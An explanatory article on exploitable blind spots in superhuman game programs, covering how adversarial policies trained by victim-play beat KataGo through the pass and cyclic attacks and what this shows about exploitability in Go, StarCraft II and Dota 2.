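# Exploitable blind spots in superhuman Go and real-time strategy programs

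## How the programs learn, and how a strong player can still be exploitable

Several of the strongest game-playing programs of the past decade learned mainly by self-play, meaning from games against copies of themselves. Self-play produced Go programs far stronger than any human professional, and variants of it produced programs that beat leading professionals at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. All of these programs have also lost to opponents who found and targeted a weakness. The clearest case is KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though a novice can beat that second program.

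A blind spot here is a class of positions that a program misjudges badly and that an opponent can create on purpose. The evidence comes from KataGo and related Go programs, from AlphaStar, which Google's DeepMind built for StarCraft II, and from OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built for Dota 2.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. A stone never moves, but the opponent may capture it. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

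Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups will survive. If a black group encloses one empty point and White has filled all its outside liberties, White can capture the group by playing on that point. If the group encloses two separate empty points, White can't capture it, because a white stone on either point would have no liberties while the other point would still be a liberty for the black group. Players call these points eyes. A group with two eyes is alive for good, and a group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is dead. Dead stones usually stay on the board, because capturing them would waste moves. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the players race to fill liberties, and the group with more of them normally wins. Some of these fights end in a standoff called seki, where whoever moves first loses stones, so both players do best to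 leave the position alone.

A stone that captures a single stone can sometimes be recaptured immediately, and the two players could repeat this forever. The ko rule prevents this by barring the immediate recapture, so a player who wants to retake must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Most rule sets go further with a superko rule, which *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes as a ban on repeating any earlier state of the board.

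A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones border. White receives a bonus, called the komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5 points, with the half point preventing draws. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs need a rule that doesn't depend on agreement, and Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for their matches. This version counts a stone left on the board as alive unless it lies in territory the opponent could keep even by passing every turn. A player can therefore lose the points for a whole region because of one stray enemy stone.

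### How a Go program learns from itself

KataGo follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network takes in a position and gives two outputs. The policy head assigns each possible move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. The network can play on its own by picking moves from the policy head. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's strongest well-tested network of 2022 played at about the level of a weak professional this way.

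Monte Carlo tree search then improves on the network's first guess. Starting from the current position, the search builds a tree of moves and replies, one position at a time. Each such step is a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches before it plays. To choose where the tree grows next, the search walks down from the current position. At a position x where the program is to move, it follows the move c with the highest value of

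Q(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here Q(c) is the average of the value head's estimates over everything the search has examined below move c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N counts the visits so far, and α is a constant. At the opponent's turns the search runs the same calculation with the signs reversed. The Q term favors moves that have scored well so far. The other term is a bonus that favors moves with a high policy probability and few visits. If α is 1 and N(x) is 101, a move with a probability of 60% and 79 visits gets a bonus of 0.075, while an untried move with a probability of 1% gets 0.1, so the search eventually tries unlikely moves too. When the visits run out, the program usually plays the most visited move.

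The program trains by playing itself, adjusting the policy head toward the moves the search selected and the value head toward the result of the game. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training targets for the network. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million self-play games.

Each doubling of KataGo's search visits adds roughly the same amount of strength. But the search depends on the value head to evaluate the positions at the tips of the tree. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, a search among them averages the same mistake many times. The search can correct the mistake only if some line runs deep enough to reach the capture. Self-play has a similar limit, since it can correct an error only in positions that come up when the program plays itself.

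### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a war game that professionals mostly play one against one. Each player picks one of three races, gathers resources with worker units, constructs buildings and raises an army, all in real time rather than in turns. Players see only what lies near their own units and have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. DeepMind announced its StarCraft II program in *AlphaStar* (2019), which puts the number of legal actions at about 10 to the 26th power at every step and notes that the game, like rock-paper-scissors, has no single best strategy. AlphaStar's network first learned to imitate human games. It then improved through league training, in which a varied population of agents play one another and some are given separate goals, such as beating one particular rival.

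In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities and spends gold on items that make the hero stronger. As in StarCraft, fog hides the parts of the map away from a team's own units and buildings. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimate that a game lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from their program, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It started from random settings (OpenAI, 2018) and used neither human games nor tree search.

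AlphaZero-style tree search suits Go because nothing on the board is hidden. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) points out that in games with hidden information, this kind of search can produce strong play but cannot minimize what a well-prepared opponent gains. A poker or StarCraft player has to be unpredictable to be safe, but a perfect Go player could reveal every move in advance without losing anything. So if a Go program keeps losing to the same trick, it must be playing bad moves rather than just being predictable.

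### Average strength and worst-case strength

A win rate averages a program's results over the opponents it happened to face. An Elo rating, which summarizes many results in one number, in effect does the same. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for four days. Berner and colleagues report that the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and lost 42 games to 29 of those teams. The win rate describes how the program does against the average opponent, so someone looking for a weakness will learn more from the 42 losses.

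Worst-case strength is the result against whichever opponent does best. To state it exactly, call the rule by which a player, human or program, picks the next move in any position a policy. The best response to a policy is the policy that scores highest against it, given that it stays fixed. Exploitability is how much a policy loses to its best response, compared with perfect play. For a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give a definition that comes to this:

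exploitability of π = V − min u(π, σ)

Here u(π, σ) is the average score of policy π against policy σ, and the minimum runs over every σ the opponent could adopt. V is the value of the game, which is the average score when both sides play perfectly. When the two seats differ, as Black and White do, Timbers and colleagues average the losses for the two seats. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the amount a best-responding opponent earns above its own value of the game.

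Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the formula. Score a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, so that V is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games, loses 30% and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.1 points a game. Always playing rock would only break even against this player, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1. The same player breaks even against an opponent who mixes the three choices equally, so those games don't reveal the flaw. The equal mix has an exploitability of zero, but it also never gains from an opponent's mistakes.

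A program can have a nearly perfect average score and still be as exploitable as the scoring allows. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a program that always beats 9,999 of 10,000 possible opponents and always loses to the last one averages 0.9998. In a game that perfect players would split evenly, its exploitability is 1, the maximum. A tester who draws 100 of those opponents at random has a 99% chance of missing the one that beats it. But anyone who has played that opponent can copy its strategy and beat the program every time, as long as the program stays the same.

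Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, though nobody would call them equally good. They propose also measuring how hard the best response is to learn. Computing exploitability exactly is infeasible for Go, because it would mean going through a game tree with about 10^170 decision points. Researchers can instead hold one player fixed and train an opponent against it, which gives a lower bound on the fixed player's exploitability. If the opponent wins, the fixed player has a weakness. It may still have one if the opponent fails, since a better opponent might have succeeded.

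Ordinary matches can badly understate how exploitable a program is, which can be calculated exactly in small enough games. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a program to play Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. The program lost 0.72 units a game to an opponent that was approaching perfect play. A best response to the program would have won 2.39 units a game, slightly more than the 2.37 that a best response wins against a player who acts at random.

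For Go, Tseng and colleagues use several practical tests instead of the single number. They ask whether an opponent can lead a program into game-losing blunders that a human would not make, how much computing power it takes to train an opponent that beats the program, and, more tentatively, whether the program can overcome a weakness by searching longer during play. They call the program under attack the victim, and the program that learns to beat that particular victim the adversary. The victim's policy includes its search, so KataGo at 1 visit and KataGo at 4,096 visits are different policies even though they share a network, and a trick that beats one may fail against the other.

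### Non-transitivity

Results in Go can be non-transitive, which means that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The strongest adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any amateur. Yet one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 playing White.

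Wang and colleagues concede that the adversary was handicapped in its losses to people because its search treated every opponent as if it were KataGo. But they think a correct model of a human opponent would not help it much, because its tricks carry over poorly even to other versions of KataGo. They put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

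The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. This triangle shows that the adversary wins by exploiting KataGo rather than by playing better Go, since a novice would have no chance against a player stronger than KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent the triangle because they place all players on a single scale. Some recent work on game-playing programs, including that of Li and colleagues, therefore ranks players by methods that allow for such cycles.

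### What "superhuman" has meant

The claim that KataGo is superhuman rests on a chain of comparisons. An older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues inferred that it would win at least 90% of its games against the best human, then used matches between programs to compare KataGo with it. The 2022 KataGo network rated about 2,738 without search, about 3,063 at 8 visits and about 4,500 at 512 visits, on a scale where the top human stood at 3,845. They call this network superhuman beyond 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold at 64 visits for the stronger network of December 2023.

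Two of the estimate's assumptions are weak. It assumes a true win rate of 90%, but twenty straight wins support only 83% or more at the usual level of confidence. It also assumes that ratings are transitive among strong players. At several thousand visits, KataGo's margin over the best humans is wide enough to absorb a good deal of error, so calling it superhuman at such settings seems safe. The label describes results against opponents who try to play good Go, as professionals do.

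OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none in April 2019, and Berner and colleagues call its play superhuman on that basis. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out several items. Two games are a small sample, though the public games that followed provide more evidence. The claim is reasonable for the restricted game it learned, but does not extend to Dota 2 as professionals normally play it.

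AlphaStar was not shown to be superhuman. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. TLO was playing a race that was not his specialty, and all the games used one race and one map. The program could also read the details of every visible unit at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to use the camera and had trained for seven days. DeepMind claimed the first defeat of a top professional by an AI, and the title of the team's *Nature* article later in 2019 used the term "Grandmaster level", which refers to the top league of human players. Both claims are more modest than superhuman play. Very good players regularly lose to each other, so a defeat of AlphaStar is weaker evidence of a blind spot than a defeat of KataGo by someone any professional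 would beat.

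## How an adversary is trained against a frozen Go program

The method that beat KataGo grew out of research on simulated robots. By 2019 researchers knew that small changes to an image's pixels could make a classifier misjudge it, and that similar changes could mislead game-playing programs that take in images. But an attacker usually can't edit what another player sees, so Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether an attacker could get the same effect just by taking part in the game and acting in ways that would mislead the other player's program.

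### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues froze programs that another team had trained by self-play to control humanoid robots in simple contests. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers trained a new blocker against the frozen runner. It won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker, but it never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without any contact. In a sumo contest, where falling over loses the game, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three frozen programs fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the kneeling adversary did worse than an ordinary opponent.

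Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Let s be the current state, a the adversary's action and b the victim's action, and let T give the probabilities of the next state. If the victim's policy π never changes, the adversary faces the rule

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

Because the victim is frozen, its behavior is a fixed part of the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the best response to it. Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary for winning and penalized it for losing or tying. They needed to see only the victim's actions. Each adversary trained for about eight hours on four processor cores. This covered 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train its victim.

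Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would confuse the runner. A blocker that moved at random and another that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of their games. In a penalty shootout, such opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so the victims there were more fragile. The researchers also hid the adversary by giving the runner a fixed position for the blocker. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, which shows that the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw and hardly at all by getting in its way. Against the ordinary blocker, the blinded runner did worse than before.

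Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they got a new adversary that won at least as often as the first and that lay on the ground and tripped the runner.

### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues adapted this method to Go after one of them, Michael Dennis, constructed a board position that KataGo misjudged. They assumed gray-box access, meaning the attacker can query KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

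"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" calls its training procedure victim-play. The procedure resembles KataGo's own training, except that the adversary plays against a frozen KataGo. Only the adversary's turns go into the training data, because training on KataGo's turns would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo.

The tree search also has to change. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies, since the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this against KataGo would be predicting the wrong player. Wang and colleagues therefore had the search consult KataGo's network whenever it reached a position where KataGo was to move:

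- On the adversary's turn, choose a move by the same formula as in ordinary search.
- On KataGo's turn, draw a move at random with the probabilities that KataGo's policy head gives.

In that formula, the average values Q and visit counts N now cover only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move.

Suppose a trap fails against one correct reply and wins against every other. An ordinary search would focus increasingly on the correct reply and reject the trap. The adversarial search instead samples replies from KataGo's policy head. If the policy head gives the correct reply a probability of only 2%, the search will sample it about twice in a hundred tries and estimate the trap's chance of winning at 98%. The trap is still bad Go, and a decent human player would refute it.

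The sampling variant of this search is an exact model of KataGo when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo does search. A refinement that averages the network's output over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does, performed no better. Wang and colleagues also built a recursive variant, which runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's tree. This is far more accurate but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An adversary using 600 visits against a KataGo using 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits for each move.

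Simulating only part of KataGo's search can still help the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, found five positions in which a later adversary made a move that lost a won game against KataGo at a million visits. The adversary found the right move in three of them when it simulated 100 of KataGo's visits, and in all five when it simulated 100,000.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also steers training toward finding weaknesses rather than producing a slightly better KataGo. The network was small, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation of KataGo's strongest network. An untrained network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, which would normally leave it with little to learn from. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns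 to predict things like which player will own each point on the board, and a lost game still provides that information.

A curriculum also made the start of training easier. KataGo's developers publish its older networks, so the adversary could begin with a weaker victim and move on once it won more than half its games. In the first run, it played six networks in turn, all without search, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The second run had 28 stages. It started with a much earlier network, reached the strongest one at stage 11, and then raised that network's visits in steps to 131,072. From two visits on, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance. At the same time, Timbers and colleagues developed a similar search and curriculum to attack a copy of AlphaZero.

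### The pass attack

The first run produced an adversary that Wang and colleagues call the pass-adversary. Using 600 visits per move, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days on Nvidia V100 data-center GPUs, or 0.13% of the estimated 15,881 or more GPU-days used to train the KataGo network.

The *Pass attack* page on the project's website shows the games. The adversary takes a corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters some weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

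This result follows from the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, which Tromp (2014) sets out in *The game of Go*. An empty point counts for a player only if no path of neighboring empty points connects it to an enemy stone, so KataGo does not score the empty points around the scattered stones.

Suppose Black holds a corner with 20 stones and 60 empty points, and has 10 hopeless stones in White's area. White has 70 stones there, and the remaining 201 points are empty and connect to stones of both colors. If both players pass, Black scores 90 and White scores 76.5, including komi. If White captured the 10 stones first and kept the area, White would score 281 before komi and Black would score 80.

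KataGo's network misjudged these positions. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move before the end of the game, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by about 86. Wang and colleagues suspect that such positions hardly ever came up in KataGo's self-play. The adversary's much smaller network did learn to judge them. It predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, and the adversary won 98.8%.

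Simpler attacks also had some success. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the strongest network playing without search, mostly because of the komi. The older network used at the start of the curriculum, also playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random.

A little search was enough to stop the pass attack. Using the sampling variant and 200 visits, the adversary won all 160 test games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. The recursive variant won 88% at 8 visits and 8% at 16, and by 32 visits the attack stopped working. Giving the adversary more visits didn't help. So in these tests the pass attack never beat KataGo at a superhuman setting. The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), had reported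 the first successful attack on a Go program at the level of a top professional, and wins in more than half the games against KataGo with enough search to be near-superhuman.

### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players thought the adversary hadn't really won. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several commenters pointed out that KataGo would have won these games under the rules that people use. For example, according to the KGS Go server's *Supported Rule Sets*, players using Chinese rules who disagree about which stones are dead undo their passes and play the position out. KataGo would then have captured the adversary's scattered stones. One commenter thought KataGo deserved praise for passing as its human users would want.

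Programs in training need automatic scoring. In *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, David Wu, posting as lightvector, explains that area scoring works well for this because the players can capture all the dead stones without changing the result.

A more serious objection was that KataGo had trained under different rules from those of the match. Its training games used a modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a player needn't capture dead stones inside pass-alive territory, which the player would keep even after passing every turn. KataGo would have been right to pass if its territory had been pass-alive, but the stones around it were not yet safe enough. KataGo also lost under the modified rules, and a commenter who had raised the objection withdrew it.

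Wang and colleagues used the modified rules in their matches. These rules were the most common in KataGo's training, and KataGo's network receives the rules in force as an input. The team also switched off an optional setting that makes KataGo pass earlier for the convenience of human opponents.

In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors, whom Mind Matters (2022) identifies as Tony Wang, conceded that the adversary won on a technicality, but said "it was a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of". He added that KataGo detects that passing would lose when it has a larger search budget. A critic answered that training could have taught the network about this danger, but that the relevant positions may have been too rare for it to learn.

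Wu was not very worried. According to the same discussion, he reproduced the network's mistake but found that even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from passing in the published positions. On this view, the network's job is to suggest moves for the search to check. His finding may be compatible with the 88% win rate at 8 visits, since the adversary simulated KataGo's search in those games and could steer toward positions where that search still failed.

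The critics' argument about the rules is the weaker one, because KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to play. But they are right that the weakness had little practical importance, because hardly anyone uses KataGo with so little search.

Other critics complained that textbooks already covered how simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable policies. The authors replied that most of the machine learning experts they consulted had expected the attack to fail. Researchers knew in theory that self-play could leave exploitable gaps, but not how easily someone could find one in a strong Go program.

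### The patch and the second run

Wang and colleagues then removed the passing problem by hand. Their patch prevents KataGo from passing until its only legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. It also forbids moves inside that territory, since KataGo might otherwise fill its own liberties and lose the stones. The patched KataGo won about 46% of its games against the original, both without search and at 2,048 visits, so it lost little strength. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

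But the patch created a new weakness. In a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so a player with no other useful move should pass, but the patched KataGo often can't. In one position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play into the seki and lost by 25.5. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network rather than from random weights, learned to set up these positions repeatedly. It lost to the original KataGo, which could still pass.

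The main second run, which started from random weights, found a more general attack. Its adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones, a strategy now known as the cyclic attack, and never through an early pass. It also won all 1,000 games against the unpatched network playing without search, so it wasn't exploiting a flaw in the patch.

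This run took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, although the adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had. Games late in the curriculum took a lot of compute because KataGo searched so much on every move. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Telling an exploit from stronger play

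Someone could also beat KataGo by training a better Go program. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call that an attack, even if a more efficient method required little computation. They therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used in training and during play, and looked for opponents that could beat the adversary but lost to KataGo.

The pass-adversary's small training budget is good evidence that it didn't become a strong player. The original KataGo took 513 V100 GPU-days to surpass ELF OpenGo, which had beaten top professionals 20–0, and the pass-adversary used about 4% of that. The second adversary used more than four times as much as the original KataGo. Although that was 14% of the later network's budget, it was enough that the adversary could have become a strong player.

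During play, the pass-adversary searched 600 visits per move against an opponent that didn't search at all, which would be a large advantage for a normal program. The second adversary also used 600 visits, but it beat opponents that used thousands or even millions.

Both the pass-adversary and the second adversary lost to a novice on the team, who beat the pass-adversary by an overwhelming margin with either color.

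The pass-adversary's results against older networks fit this explanation. As training continued, its win rate against the first network in its curriculum fell from above 90% to about 22%, while it kept winning nearly every game against the latest and strongest one. If it had been improving at Go in general, the older network should have become easier to beat. The patch is a more direct test of the cause. It stopped KataGo from passing early while barely changing its strength, and the pass-adversary's win rate fell from 99.9% to zero.

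## The cyclic attack: what happens on the board and why the program misjudges it

The adversary from the second training run, which Wang and colleagues call the cyclic-adversary, wins by capturing a cyclic group, a connected chain of stones that forms a ring around some of the other player's stones. KataGo builds the ring itself, usually while it is far ahead. Wang and colleagues learned that Go programs had trouble with rings only after training this adversary.

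### One game in stages

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a commentary by Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player, on a typical game. The adversary played White and used 600 search visits per move. KataGo, patched against early passing, played Black and used 1,600, far more than it needs to beat the best humans.

The adversary played poorly from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine thinks a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

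At move 20, White began building a square block of four stones in one quarter of the board. The block was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White stayed mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and let Black dominate the center. Pelrine suspects this makes the trap easier to build, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

At move 74, White began to use its dead stones. Black's stones linked into a ring in the top left, and White surrounded it from outside over more than 100 moves.

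The white stones in the middle were dead only as long as the ring around them was safe. White had isolated the ring from the rest of Black's stones, so unless Black played moves to save it, White could fill its liberties and capture it. The inner stones don't need to live for this to work. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post that explains the attack to human players, the attacker only has to keep the ring from breaking out.

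KataGo could have saved the ring at any point until White's move 189, and it would still have won by a huge margin. The saving moves were so simple that Pelrine thinks someone with a few months' experience might have found one, but KataGo didn't. After move 189 no defense worked, and 109 moves later White won by 83.5 points.

The adversary gives away so much of the board that it usually wins or loses by a wide margin. *Adversarial policies in Go* displays ten games at 4,096 visits, of which the adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5. The attack also needs space. When Wang and colleagues tried smaller boards, the adversary won only on those of at least 12×12, which are also the sizes on which it sets up a ring.

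Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and let KataGo escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another group. Most of these moves were also ordinary moves for finishing a won game, so KataGo may have played them without detecting the danger. Its wins are therefore weak evidence that it judged the ring correctly.

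The adversary learned a different trap before the cyclic attack. Around step 220 million of its 545 million training steps, it surrounded a large KataGo group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and the adversary then captured everything. This trap beat KataGo when it played without search but almost never worked when it used 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked ring-shaped groups, but it did not start to win consistently against opponents that searched until near 500 million.

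While the adversary was learning the earlier trap, its results against a much weaker, early KataGo network got worse. Pelrine attributes this to the weak network making many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, some of which happened to save the group. The stronger networks defended less when they were ahead, which is normally more efficient.

### How KataGo's estimate changes during a game

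In games it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

Wang and colleagues measured the size of this error with cross-entropy loss, a standard score for predictions:

loss = −ln(p)

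Here p is the probability that the program gave to the side that eventually won. A program that rates a game as even scores 0.69 whoever wins, and one that gives itself a 99% chance and then loses scores 4.6. In games that the adversary won against KataGo at 4,096 visits, KataGo's average loss stayed well above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is consistent with KataGo's estimate of its winning chances collapsing just before the capture, because play often continues for dozens of moves afterward.

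In some games the estimate swings back and forth first. In one game on the website, the adversary played Black against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At move 248, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91%. The estimate fell below 1% at its next turn and was back above 99% by move 254. It fell below 1% at move 266, rose to 99% at move 268 and fell below 1% again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the following move and won by 140.5 points. The players were fighting a ko during these moves, so the swings may have depended on whether the capture was close enough for the search to find at each turn.

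### Why more search helps but does not cure the problem

Wang and colleagues tested the fully trained adversary, always at 600 visits, against KataGo with very different amounts of search.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
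| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary gained most of its strength well before its training ended. After 750 GPU-days, about a third of the total and 4.7% of KataGo's compute, it won 64.6% of its games against the patched version at 4,096 visits.

The last two results come from 50 games each. A 72% win rate in 50 games is compatible with a true rate of roughly 58% to 84%, so the difference from 82% could be chance. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran KataGo's search on 10 parallel threads at one million visits and on 1,024 threads at ten million. For a given number of visits, more threads usually make KataGo somewhat weaker. Even so, KataGo at ten million visits should be far stronger than any human. A search of that size takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

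The win rate also understates how often KataGo fell into the trap. The adversary lost nine games at one million visits, but Pelrine found that in five of them it had trapped the ring and reached a winning position before losing. Together with its 41 wins, that means the adversary reached a winning position in at least 46 of the 50 games.

Search can correct the value head's mistake only if it follows some line deep enough to reach the capture. But if the value head rates nearly every continuation as a win, its ratings barely distinguish the dangerous line from the others, and the search divides its visits mostly according to the policy head's probabilities.

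Suppose that White needs three more moves to capture the ring, and that the search gives each one 5% of the visits that reach the position before it. Only about one visit in 8,000 will follow all three moves, even if Black's replies don't divide the visits further. A search of 4,096 visits will probably miss the capture, while a search of one million will reach it about 125 times. If White needs five moves, only one visit in 3.2 million will reach the capture. An adversary can therefore offset a very large increase in search by setting the trap a few moves earlier.

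For 25 of the adversary's wins in each of two settings, Pelrine found the last position from which KataGo could still have won and counted the moves from there to the capture. The count averaged 6.4 moves when an earlier version of the adversary played KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 when the final version played KataGo at ten million visits. The shortest counts in the first setting were three moves, and none in the second were under five. Pelrine also found the positions in the second setting more complicated.

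The adversary's win rate can fall as KataGo searches more, even if KataGo judges rings no better. More search makes KataGo less like the opponent that the adversary simulates, and it may also change which positions KataGo enters. Wang and colleagues compare this change to a dislike of mushrooms, which makes a person less likely to eat a poisonous one but not necessarily better at recognizing it. In tests, an older version of the adversary won every game with the recursive search but lost some with the sampling search, which takes less compute. So part of KataGo's apparent improvement came from the adversary's poor model of KataGo.

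To separate these effects, the researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move at 1,600 visits and reran the search with more visits. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. Since the positions were the same each time, this is better evidence that search improves KataGo's judgment. In one of the two remaining positions, KataGo chose an inconclusive move at 500,000 visits. Such moves are often threats that the opponent has to answer, and they push the capture deeper into the search tree without preventing it.

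A harder test used five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits. Given one billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. Wang and colleagues estimate that one billion visits is about a hundred times the search used in typical computer tournaments. Search alone is therefore an impractical fix, although an unlimited search would eventually find the right move in any position.

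### The liberty-counting hypothesis

Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each of its many layers, every point on the board combines information from the 3×3 square around it. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to pass from neighbor to neighbor over many layers. Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones in each direction.

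This works for a group that has ends. Suppose four stones in a row, A, B, C and D, contribute 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties, with none counted twice, so the group has four. A passes 1 to B, B adds nothing and passes 1 to C, and C adds 2 and passes 3 to D. D adds 1 and gets 4. Totals also pass from D towards A in the same way, so C receives 1 from each side, adds its own 2 and also gets 4. After three steps nothing changes, because there are no stones beyond A or D to add more.

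Now treat A, B, C and D as four sections of a ring, with D connected back to A. The ring still has four liberties, but the totals have nowhere to stop. After four steps, the total that reaches A from D includes the liberties of D, C, B and A itself, which makes 4. The total arriving from the other side is also 4. When A adds its own liberty, it gets 9. After eight steps each incoming total is 8, and A gets 17. In general, if a ring has L liberties and the totals have gone around k times, a section with l liberties of its own gets

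estimate = l + 2kL

A ring about to die could therefore look like one with liberties to spare. Real rings are larger than this example, but Wu describes the information as passing through dozens of steps, which would be enough to carry it around many of them. A network could keep track of which liberties it had already counted, but that would take a more complicated procedure and more of the network's capacity.

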